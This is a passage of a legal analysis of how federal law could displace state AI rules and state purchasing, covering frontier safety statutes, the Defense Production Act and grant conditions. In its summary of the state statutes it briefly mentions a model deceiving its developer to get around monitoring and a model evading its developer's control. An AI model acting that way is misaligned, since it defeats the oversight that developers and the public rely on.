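The equal-protection argument would be of little use against California's and New York's frontier safety statutes, because a company can comply with them without considering anyone's race or sex. It would be even less relevant to California's purchase of Claude.

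### The interstate commerce argument

The administration also complained in its order that some states regulate beyond their borders. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, had made a similar argument in September 2025, based on the dormant Commerce Clause. The firm argued that some AI laws burden the national market far more than they help anyone. Unlike most claims under that rule, its argument did not depend on a state favouring its own businesses.

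It relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its fruit in the state instead of across the border in California, so that buyers would know the high-quality melons came from Arizona. Complying would have meant building a packing plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court held that a law that treats local and outside businesses alike can still be invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

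*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that argument much harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and get nearly all of it from other states, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. The pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. All nine justices rejected the idea that large effects in other states make a state law almost automatically invalid.

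Five justices voted to dismiss the producers' claim under the *Pike* test, but for different reasons. Some thought judges could not weigh the welfare of pigs against the profits of farmers. Others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden on interstate commerce. Six justices still believed that courts could sometimes strike down a law that did not discriminate, so the argument is weaker after *Ross* but still available.

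The argument is strongest for AI because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so one state's rule about training can in effect apply nationwide. A farmer, by contrast, can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere. If two states made incompatible demands, a developer might have to leave one of them or build a separate model at great expense.

The frontier statutes do not put developers in that position, because they mostly require published safety plans and incident reports, which a company can produce without changing its model for each state. Andreessen Horowitz doubted that New York's statute would do much for safety, but after *Ross* a court is unlikely to overrule the state legislature on that question. In *Pike*, the Court distinguished Arizona's melon rule from safety laws, where courts have long accepted local regulation. Bullock expected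 these statutes to survive, though he thought a state that exempted its own AI companies from a burdensome rule would probably lose.

### Agreements with other countries

Federal foreign policy can displace state law even when Congress has passed no statute. Before the Second World War, many European Jews bought life insurance that the insurers never paid out. In 1999 California required insurers doing business there to disclose every policy they or their related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. President Clinton took a softer approach. In 2000 he reached an agreement with Germany on a fund of 10 billion Deutsche marks for victims of the Nazis, and promised to try to persuade states not to interfere.

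The Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). The agreement with Germany did not say that it overrode state law, but the majority found it enough that California was using penalties where the president had chosen voluntary cooperation. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that no formal statement of federal policy expressed disapproval of state disclosure laws, and that courts should not infer that disapproval.

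An agreement with China on AI could also displace state law if it were a Senate-approved treaty written to take effect as domestic law, or if Congress passed a statute to carry it out. An informal understanding between presidents would be a much weaker basis for displacing state law. *Medellín* described the *Garamendi* line of cases as covering a narrow set of circumstances, in which presidents settled legal claims between Americans and foreign governments or citizens, and rules for AI would not be settlements of that kind.

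Even if a court extended *Garamendi* to AI, it would look for a clear conflict. A general promise to keep AI under human control would not conflict with a California law requiring safety plans. The outcome might be different if the United States and China agreed to exchange confidential reports about AI accidents, and a state then required companies to publish the same reports. The federal government could argue that publication would make China less willing to share.

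The federal government has lost a similar case. During Trump's first term, it sued California for linking its carbon market with Quebec's, arguing partly that the link interfered with the president's climate diplomacy. In 2020 a federal trial judge rejected that claim because he found no clear conflict with a specific federal policy.

State bans on Chinese AI may be the most exposed to federal override. Texas, New York and other states barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in 2025. If a president promised China fair treatment for its AI products and Congress backed the deal, those bans would look much more like the Massachusetts boycott that the Supreme Court struck down in *Crosby*. Such a deal could limit some state purchasing, but it would give the federal government little reason to object to a state buying from an American company.

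### From a ten-year ban to the FRONTIER Act

Congress can override state AI law without these problems if it passes a law that regulates private companies and so meets the test in *Murphy*. Its attempts so far vary widely in how much state law they would displace, and most would leave states free to choose what they buy.

The broadest proposal was a ten-year moratorium that House Republicans put into a budget bill in 2025. The House text would have barred states and localities from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or systems, with some exceptions. A state could still have bought Claude, because buying software is not regulating it. One exception also protected procurement changes that made it easier to adopt AI. But a state rule that excluded vendors without certain safeguards would have been at risk, because it would have made adoption harder.

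The Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Its supporters failed to agree on a compromise, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls this a clear rejection of the moratorium. But the margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the senator leading the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost. By November, House Republican leaders were considering preemption again, this time in the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*), but that attempt also failed.

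Trump's December order directed his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, but not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or "State government procurement and use of AI". That limit applies only to the proposal, so the litigation task force could still sue over a state purchasing rule, although the administration would find it awkward to explain why it was challenging a type of rule it had chosen to exempt.

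On March 20, 2026, the White House published its framework, which was only a recommendation. It urged Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability and to avoid creating a new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). If the advisers followed their instructions, it did not propose overriding state purchasing laws.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would add federal rules while limiting state ones. Frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and independent auditors would regularly check how well the developers were controlling the risks. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development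 of any artificial intelligence model". The draft exempted laws that apply to businesses generally and laws on what happens after a model's release.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could preempt the three state frontier statutes in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thought courts would probably read it more broadly, because "specifically regulating" has no settled meaning and the draft's definition of development included choosing what to train a model to do and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. He considered the federal half of the draft the best proposal yet for governing frontier AI, but opposed the bill as written because of the state laws it would displace.

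Under the definition, a state could not have required a developer to keep a promise about testing a model before release, because that would regulate development. A law about contractual limits on how customers use a finished model, such as Anthropic's two limits, would have had a better chance of surviving. Limits trained into the model would probably have counted as development.

Ordinary state purchases would also have survived, because a state does not regulate a model by choosing to buy it. A purchasing rule that dictated how vendors trained all their models would have been harder to defend, especially after *Gould*.

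The draft also dealt with a problem that preemption could create for vendors under federal pressure. If federal rules replaced state ones, the federal government might be responsible for enforcing a vendor's safety obligations while also wanting the vendor to drop its limits. The draft would have let state attorneys general share the power to enforce the federal rules, so that, in the words of the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), "the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

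Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would explicitly preserve state procurement, state laws protecting children, and state rules for businesses that use AI. It is the clearest of these texts on purchasing. Under it, California could keep its Claude subscriptions and probably its vendor standards, as long as those standards concerned what the state bought.

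In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher bill. Their draft would override state AI laws, require AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It is unclear whether the draft would also override state purchasing rules. The power to block a model could matter more, because a state cannot buy a model that its developer is not allowed to release.

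None of these proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes before then. Democrats will control the next House. On November 19 Trahan's office outlined a revised version based on "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

A federal floor that allowed more protective state laws would suit a state that wants to support vendors' safety commitments, but somebody would have to decide which laws counted as more protective. California might require more public disclosure than the federal law but weaker audits. Unless Congress explained how to compare the laws, developers and states would probably end up in court over each provision.

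## State laws that make safety commitments binding, and their limits in federal work

Congress had not displaced the state frontier laws by early December, so an AI vendor can still cite them in negotiations with a federal buyer. The company would say that state law forbids it to drop a safety commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a negotiator who cannot give way may get better terms than one who would rather not. This works only if the other side believes in the constraint, cannot remove it, and prefers a deal on those terms to no deal.

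That last condition was missing in Anthropic's case, since Hegseth said he had other vendors. A legal duty could still help a vendor by shifting the dispute from the company to the state, which has its own lawyers and voters. But it could also hurt the vendor, because the D.C. Circuit majority focused on the effects of Anthropic's restrictions, whatever the company's reasons for them. On that reasoning, a vendor barred by state law from lifting a restriction might look like a greater supply-chain risk than one that officials could still persuade.

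### What the three frontier laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists January 1, 2027, as the effective date. Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, and the first to require yearly independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

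The three laws share most of their wording. They define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, though Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 by 2027. The law firm also points out that a developer can't avoid the laws by moving, because they apply to any company whose models people in those states can use.

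The state laws share the same central duty. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, as the California text puts it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework describes how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes when a model has them, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models.

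Leading developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus around them in several state bills. The laws largely let companies decide what to put in the documents. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and lets the public judge it.

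For a vendor under pressure, the important part of these laws is the duty to "comply with" its own framework. The law firm Clark Hill notes that in Illinois a developer can be liable when its practices diverge from its published commitments. In all three states the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, even if no harm follows.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
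|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
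| Exception for conflicting federal contracts | Yes | No | No |

Critical safety incidents include a death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by a model that its developer has lost control of. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

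*Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 comparison by the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That list does not include limits on what customers do with a model.

### Surveillance, weapons and catastrophic risk

The frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which all three laws define in the same way. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

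- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Mass surveillance doesn't fit this definition, because it need not injure anyone or damage any property. Lethal autonomous warfare comes closer, because a weapon that chose its own targets and killed 60 civilians might count as unsupervised conduct that would be murder if a human did it.

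But all three laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The Department of War had asked Anthropic for "all lawful uses", so the exclusion covers almost exactly what it wanted. An unlawful strike would still fall within the laws' definition of risk, but a vendor would find it hard to refuse a contract on that basis when the contract permits only lawful uses.

The exclusion probably doesn't exempt military models from the laws entirely. If a model escaped its developer's control while running on an army network, the danger would come from the model, not from a lawful government decision. A developer would therefore be wise to apply its framework to the models it builds for the military.

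The laws require a developer to publish "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" when it releases a model, but they don't require it to keep those restrictions. The publication requirement also wouldn't necessarily cover terms that a developer negotiates with a single customer, as Anthropic did with the department.

A vendor could try to get around this by writing its use limits into its framework. Suppose Anthropic's framework had included a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. California's attorney general could then argue that dropping the ban for the Pentagon violated the duty to comply with the framework. Anthropic could answer that the ban was voluntary, because the statute defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

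A developer would also have an easier option, because it may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have accepted the department's terms at the deadline on February 27 and published its revised framework and justification by March 29. Even if it had broken the framework without changing it, a single $1 million penalty would have been 0.5% of a $200 million contract, though the attorney general might have counted several violations.

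The laws would do more to make a retreat public. A developer that weakened its framework under federal pressure would have to give a reason and could not falsely claim to be following the old version. From 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an outside auditor will see the unredacted framework and report any material departures from the law's requirements. California and Illinois also forbid retaliation against safety staff who report violations to the attorney general. But all three laws let companies redact what they publish to protect national security, so the public might learn little about a change made for classified work.

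### The exception for federal contracts

California's legislature went further to avoid a conflict with the federal government. SB 53 "shall not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with" anything a frontier developer has agreed to in a federal contract. A vendor therefore could not credibly tell the Pentagon that SB 53 prevented it from accepting a contract term, because signing the contract would lift any SB 53 requirement that strictly conflicted with that term.

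The word "strictly" presumably limits the exception to cases where the developer cannot obey both the contract and the act, so a contract that only made compliance slower or more expensive would not qualify. But the exception depends on terms the developer itself agrees to, and the act does not require it to resist those terms before accepting them.

New York did not copy this exception. The bill text on the New York State Senate's site exempts only Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and universities doing academic research on AI. The Illinois act has no exception for federal contracts either.

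Suppose a developer commits in its framework to finish testing whether a model can help with biological weapons before any customer gets it. The tests take three weeks, but an army contract requires delivery in ten days. In California, the contract would prevail where the two conflict. In New York, the developer would violate its framework by delivering on time, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

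Federal law might still protect the developer in New York. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court held five to four that state law could not hold a military contractor liable for a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor had warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. The Court inferred this rule from the federal interest in getting military equipment built, not from a statute.

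*Boyle* concerned claims for injury, and a court might not extend it to a state penalty for skipping a test. If it did, a contract that specified the model and the delivery date would give the developer a much stronger defense than a clause allowing "all lawful uses", because a developer can accept that clause and still test the model first.

Cities have little room to fill these gaps. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Los Angeles might still be able to regulate surveillance uses, which fall outside catastrophic risk, but Chicago could not because Illinois reserves all regulation of frontier models to the state.

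### How intergovernmental immunity developed

States could pass stronger laws aimed directly at military or surveillance uses. These would run into intergovernmental immunity, which bars states from regulating the federal government or discriminating against it.

In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Maryland taxed banks it had not chartered, and the cashier of the national bank's Baltimore branch refused to pay. Chief Justice John Marshall rejected the tax partly because a state that taxed a federal institution burdened people who could not vote out its legislators. People across the country had created the national government and were represented in it, but only Marylanders elected Maryland's legislature.

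This is also the best argument against a state law on military AI. If California could decide which weapons American companies may help build, its voters would be making defence policy for the other 49 states.

Later cases extended the rule to federal contractors. Leslie Miller, a construction company, won a contract to build facilities at an Air Force base in Arkansas, and the state convicted it of working without a state licence. Federal officials had already judged the company responsible enough for the job, a check that procurement law required. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), because the licence rule would have given Arkansas "a virtual power of review" over that judgement.

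Federal contractors have no general exemption from state law. North Dakota required out-of-state suppliers to report liquor shipped to military bases and put special labels on the bottles, to keep untaxed liquor out of the local market. Some suppliers stopped shipping to the bases, and another raised its prices. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld the rules five to four. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that the rules regulated suppliers, not the government, and that the state's liquor system as a whole did not treat the government worse than other buyers. Higher costs for the government were not enough to make the rules invalid.

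In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington state law because it singled out federal work. The law made it easier for workers at Hanford, a site where the government once made plutonium for nuclear weapons, to claim compensation for illnesses caused by their jobs. It covered people who worked there for federal contractors, but not state employees or workers for other private companies. Despite the law's sympathetic purpose, the Court held that it discriminated against the federal government, which ended up paying the extra costs.

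### California's ban on private detention centres

*GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) is the closest precedent for a state that wants to stop companies from doing certain federal work. In 2019 California banned private companies from running detention centres in the state, with some exceptions. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relied almost entirely on such companies to hold immigrants there. The federal government and GEO Group, one of these companies, sued over the ban.

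California argued that it was regulating private businesses to protect the health and safety of people in the state. The Ninth Circuit ruled eight to three that the ban was probably unconstitutional as applied to ICE. The majority relied on *Leslie Miller*. Although the law was addressed to companies, it would have let California overrule a federal decision about how to hold detainees. ICE would have had to build and staff its own centres or move people out of the state.

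The dissenters thought a state could regulate private contractors in this way without regulating the federal government. That view has some support in *North Dakota*, where the state's rules also made federal operations harder. But the bases could still buy liquor under North Dakota's reporting and labelling rules, whereas California's ban ended the service. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a similar New Jersey law by two votes to one in 2025.

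A state has much more control over its own local governments than over private companies. In *McHenry County v. Raoul* (2022), the Seventh Circuit upheld an Illinois law that stopped counties from renting jail space to ICE, but Illinois has no such power over a private company.

### Three hypothetical laws

**A law requiring every AI vendor to keep its published use limits for all customers** has the best chance of the three in court, because it treats a federal agency like any other customer, such as a bank or a hospital, and places the duty on the vendor. The department could still buy from companies that have never published such limits.

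Two Supreme Court cases about milk prices show that a state law making safety commitments binding would be vulnerable where it conflicts with federal purchasing rules. In 1943 the Court let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum milk price against a dairy that had undercut it to supply an army camp, because the Court found no conflict with federal purchasing law. Twenty years later, in *Paul v. United States*, it refused to let California impose minimum prices on milk that military bases bought with money from Congress, because federal rules by then required competitive purchasing and a state minimum price would have defeated that competition.

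In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts. If Congress or a properly authorised regulation required that clause, a state law that stopped vendors from accepting it would conflict with federal law, as the milk price rules did in *Paul*. Even without such a requirement, the government would cite *GEO* and argue that California was controlling how soldiers use software the military has bought. Courts would probably uphold the state law for sales to ordinary customers but not for military contracts.

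Such a law might also backfire. A vendor that could never make an exception would have good reason to publish fewer limits, or to add that government customers may negotiate different terms. Under a strict version of the law, Anthropic might have had to either give up its contract or drop the restrictions it waived for the department for all its other customers too.

A milder law could require vendors to disclose that they make exceptions, without naming classified customers. This would resemble North Dakota's reporting rule and be easier to defend, but it would only protect the public from being misled, because the vendor could still drop the limit.

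If a state barred all companies from supplying AI for autonomous weapons, courts would very likely block the law as applied to the armed forces. Even though the law would not mention the Pentagon, it would in effect decide what the military can buy from companies in the state, because the Pentagon is the main American buyer of such weapons. The same problem arose in *GEO*, and it is worse here because the Constitution assigns war and the armed forces to the federal government. The state could not easily justify the law by pointing to foreign buyers either, because federal law already controls arms exports.

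The state could still ban its own police from using autonomous weapons, and it could probably ban sales to private security firms. These bans would give the law some effect even if a court blocked its application to the military.

A state ban on supplying AI for mass surveillance would have more effect outside federal work, since the state could enforce it against sales to employers, landlords and data brokers, who might all want such a system. But a federal agency with legal authority to collect the data would have strong grounds to object to a rule that cut off its suppliers, so the ban would be least reliable in the cases that worried Anthropic.

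**A state law could make vendors that accept the Pentagon's terms pay an extra tax or lose state contracts.** This is the weakest of the three options because it penalises companies for dealing with the federal government, which *United States v. Washington* forbids. Calling the exclusion a purchasing decision would not make it lawful. King County made that argument about its airport leases and lost.

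California can tax AI companies with federal contracts the same way it taxes other companies. The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982) that a state may tax a federal contractor even if the federal government bears the cost. A tax that depends on whether a company has agreed to federal terms is harder to defend legally.

A legislature could word the law neutrally, for example by taxing any vendor that sells AI without banning its use in autonomous warfare. If mainly defence suppliers paid the tax, a court would probably see that it was aimed at them. A tax credit for vendors that refused the Pentagon's terms would raise the same objection, since vendors that accepted them would pay more.

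### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

A federal order could override even a state law that survived all this. Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and put them ahead of other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Wilfully disobeying a valid order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

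It is uncertain how far this power would reach into an AI company's terms of use. Commerce Department regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms. The government could have replied that they were not regularly established because the company changed its terms for different customers.

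The type of restriction would also matter. Anthropic's two limits were contractual, so the department wanted to use an existing product without them. If a restriction were trained into the model, Anthropic would have to retrain the model to lift it, which looks more like making a company design a new product. The act's language about priorities and allocation gives less support to that demand.

A valid order would preempt any state law that forbade the sale, so the vendor could not cite that law as a reason to refuse. The same is true in New York and Illinois, even though their statutes make no exception for federal contracts.

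Section 707 of the act then removes most of the vendor's legal risk in complying with an order under the act. Nobody "shall be held liable for damages or penalties" for anything that results directly or indirectly from compliance, even if a court later finds the order invalid. On a natural reading, "penalties" includes the fines in state frontier AI laws.

The section therefore gives a vendor little reason to refuse an order until a court has reviewed it. A vendor that refuses an order later found lawful may have committed a crime, while one that complies can't be fined by the state for what it did under the order, even if the order turns out to be unlawful. A state can't change this incentive by raising its own penalties.

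In the 1970s, Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for late delivery of dozens of jets during the Vietnam War. McDonnell Douglas blamed military orders, which the government had often prioritized through informal requests. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but the Fifth Circuit overturned the award in 1976. It held that the Defense Production Act could protect a company that complied with informal priority requests as well as formal ones. A vendor might use this case to argue that section 707 of the act covers a concession made under threat of an order.

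That argument would have limits, because the requests to McDonnell Douglas were part of an established system for prioritising military production, and the dispute was about late deliveries. A threat to invoke the act against a company that rejects a contract clause is further from anything the act authorises.

Section 707 doesn't cover every cost either. Manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military used in Vietnam, settled claims by veterans who said it had made them ill, and two of the companies then asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), holding that section 707 gives a company a defence against liability but no right to be repaid for a settlement. An AI vendor that lost customers after complying would have no better claim under that section.

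Some state duties could still apply to a vendor under a federal order. A vendor ordered to supply its model without a safety limit could usually still publish a revised framework and explain the change, unless the order or secrecy law prevented it. Section 707 would not obviously excuse a failure to publish, because staying silent would not be part of complying with an order to supply the model.

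Section 707 would also do little for a vendor that signed an ordinary contract because it feared a blacklisting, since no order under the act would have required it to sign. In California, the vendor might not need that protection, because SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. In New York or Illinois, the attorney general could sue the vendor for breaking its framework, and the vendor would have to argue that *Leslie Miller* or *Boyle* protected it.

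## Federal money as pressure on states

Congress cannot order California to stop buying Claude or to repeal its frontier AI law, but it can offer California money on the condition that the state does either. Federal grants pay for about a third of what states spend, so a state may find such an offer hard to refuse. Most of the limits the Supreme Court has set on these offers concern whether the state understood the terms and had a real choice.

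### The Supreme Court's tests

In 1974 a resident of Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities, sued over its dangerous conditions. The next year Congress passed an act that gave states money for disability services and declared a right to treatment in the least restrictive setting. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this declaration did not bind Pennsylvania. Justice Rehnquist compared a grant to a contract, whose terms a state must accept knowingly. Congress therefore has to state the terms unambiguously and can't surprise the state with new ones after it has taken the money. He doubted that Pennsylvania would have agreed to rebuild its system of care in return for the $1.6 million it received in 1976.

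Mei and Broyde similarly treat funding conditions as constitutional contracts that local governments may lawfully decline. Local governments can already do so, but they lose the money.

*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) added a requirement that a grant's conditions relate to its purpose. South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, and Congress had told the transportation secretary to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from any state with a drinking age below 21. The Court upheld the condition 7–2. It reasoned that the drinking age affected road safety because young people were driving across state lines to drink, and it regarded a 5% loss as mild encouragement. Justice O'Connor dissented, arguing that the link between the drinking age and highway funding was too loose, because the same reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything in a state that affects its roads.

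The Supreme Court first found a condition on federal funding coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid funding, including for people it already covered. This funding made up over 10% of the average state's budget, and seven justices agreed that the threat of losing it left states no real choice. The Court let Congress withhold only the money for the expansion, and ten states had not expanded Medicaid by 2025.

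The highway money in *Dole* was less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts declined to say at what point between that figure and 10% a funding condition becomes coercive.

All of these tests are for terms that Congress set, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend. A president or an agency can add a condition only if Congress has authorised it. This requirement has mattered most in disputes over immigration.

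### Immigration grants in court

In January 2017 President Trump ordered officials to deny federal grants to places that restricted the sharing of immigration information. Santa Clara County, in California, drew about $1.7 billion a year from federal and federally dependent sources, roughly 35% of its revenue. San Francisco received about $1.2 billion. When they sued, the Justice Department's lawyer argued that the order covered only three grant programmes, worth less than $1 million to Santa Clara. Judge William Orrick thought this reading did not fit the order's wording, and he blocked the order in April 2017. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2018 that the president could not withhold money on terms Congress had never set.

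The Justice Department also tried a narrower measure, telling cities that took Byrne JAG grants, which fund local policing, to let immigration agents into their jails and to notify the agents before releasing anyone they wanted. The programme distributed more than $250 million a year by formula, and Chicago's share was about $2.3 million. The department relied on a statute that mentioned an official's power to place "special conditions" on grants. The Seventh Circuit held in 2018 that this phrase did not let the department create its own conditions. The First, Third and Ninth Circuits also ruled against the department, but the Second Circuit upheld the conditions in 2020 in a case brought by seven states and New York City. The Supreme Court never resolved the disagreement, because the Biden administration dropped the conditions.

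The department did better in court with competitive grants. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let it give extra points to police-hiring grant applicants that promised to cooperate on immigration. No city was entitled to one of those grants, and Congress had left the department wide discretion over who won.

The second Trump administration attached immigration terms to far more money, and lost repeatedly in the trial courts during 2025:

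- Orrick protected 16 cities and counties in April and another 34 in August from losing funds over their immigration policies.
- In September Judge William Smith of Rhode Island struck down terms on disaster and security grants to 20 states and the District of Columbia. He found them vague, unrelated to many of the grants and coercive, since states depend on disaster money.
- In November Judge John McConnell, also in Rhode Island, struck down similar terms on transportation grants to 20 states.
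- In December a third Rhode Island judge, Mary McElroy, ruled that the Department of Homeland Security had unlawfully moved about $233 million in security grants away from states with such policies.

These rulings protect only the governments that sued. In January 2026 Trump announced that from February 1 the federal government would make no payments to "sanctuary" cities or to states that had them. His administration does not seem to have fully carried this out, since it awarded California $1.4 billion for broadband later that year.

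A state has good reason to challenge a grant condition before an agency applies it, because the state may have a harder time in court once the agency has ended the grant. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health stop paying about $783 million in research grants while a lawsuit continued. Under Justice Barrett's deciding vote, claims over the ended grants go to the Court of Federal Claims, which specializes in money disputes with the government, but challenges to the underlying policy stay in ordinary district courts.

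### The broadband clause in Executive Order 14365

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021, has $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs it, made states seek new bids under rules that cut costs. That left about $21 billion unspent. In its December order, the White House told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for leftover money meant for anything other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

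California's allocation is $1.864 billion. Its networks will use $1.415 billion of that, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026), leaving $449 million, or about $11 per resident. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Vermont Overview* (2026) shows that Vermont will spend only $92.8 million of its $228.9 million allocation on networks, leaving $136.1 million, or about $210 per resident. These leftover sums are the most the two states could lose under the clause, because NTIA plans to spend some of the money on more networks.

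| Condition | Money at risk | Approximate share of a year's state budget |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking age (*Dole*) | 5% of certain highway funds | Under 0.5% |
| AI clause, California | $449 million, once | 0.1% |
| AI clause, Vermont | $136 million, once | 1.5% |
| AI clause, West Virginia | Leftover broadband funds, once | 2.8% |
| Medicaid expansion (*NFIB*) | All federal Medicaid funds, every year | Over 10% |

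McGrail (2026) gives the West Virginia figure in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* and concludes that a coercion claim would probably fail even there. This concession is more persuasive because McGrail works for an AI safety advocacy group that has reason to dislike the clause.

The states' best argument is that Congress never authorised the condition. The broadband statute does not mention AI. It divides the money among states by formula, and if a state fails to use its share, NTIA must redistribute the money by the same formula. The federal government can point out that NTIA may approve a state's plan only if the proposed use of the money is in the public interest and serves the purposes of the act. AI increases demand for fast connections, so on this view a law that holds back AI makes the new networks less valuable.

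McGrail answers that those words cover how a state spends its broadband money, not its other laws. Under the government's reading, NTIA could also punish a state for strict cryptocurrency rules. The immigration cases support McGrail's reading, since four of the five appeals courts mentioned above refused to find a power over immigration policy in general language about police grants. The Second Circuit sided with the government, so the government could still win before some judges.

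The same weakness affects the other tests. The 2021 statute gave states no notice that their AI laws might cost them broadband money, which is a problem under *Pennhurst*. The condition's relation to the programme is more debatable, because a judge who accepts that AI laws affect the value of broadband networks would probably also accept that it is related to the grant.

Congress considered setting such a condition itself. The Senate version of the 2025 moratorium offered $500 million in new broadband money to states that accepted it. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, warned that it would let NTIA take back the whole $42.45 billion and reissue it on the new terms, while Senator Ted Cruz said the terms would apply only to the new money. If Cantwell was right, states could have objected that Congress was changing a deal they had already accepted.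 The Senate then dropped the moratorium, which makes it harder to argue that NTIA already had the power to set such a condition, although courts generally give failed bills little weight.

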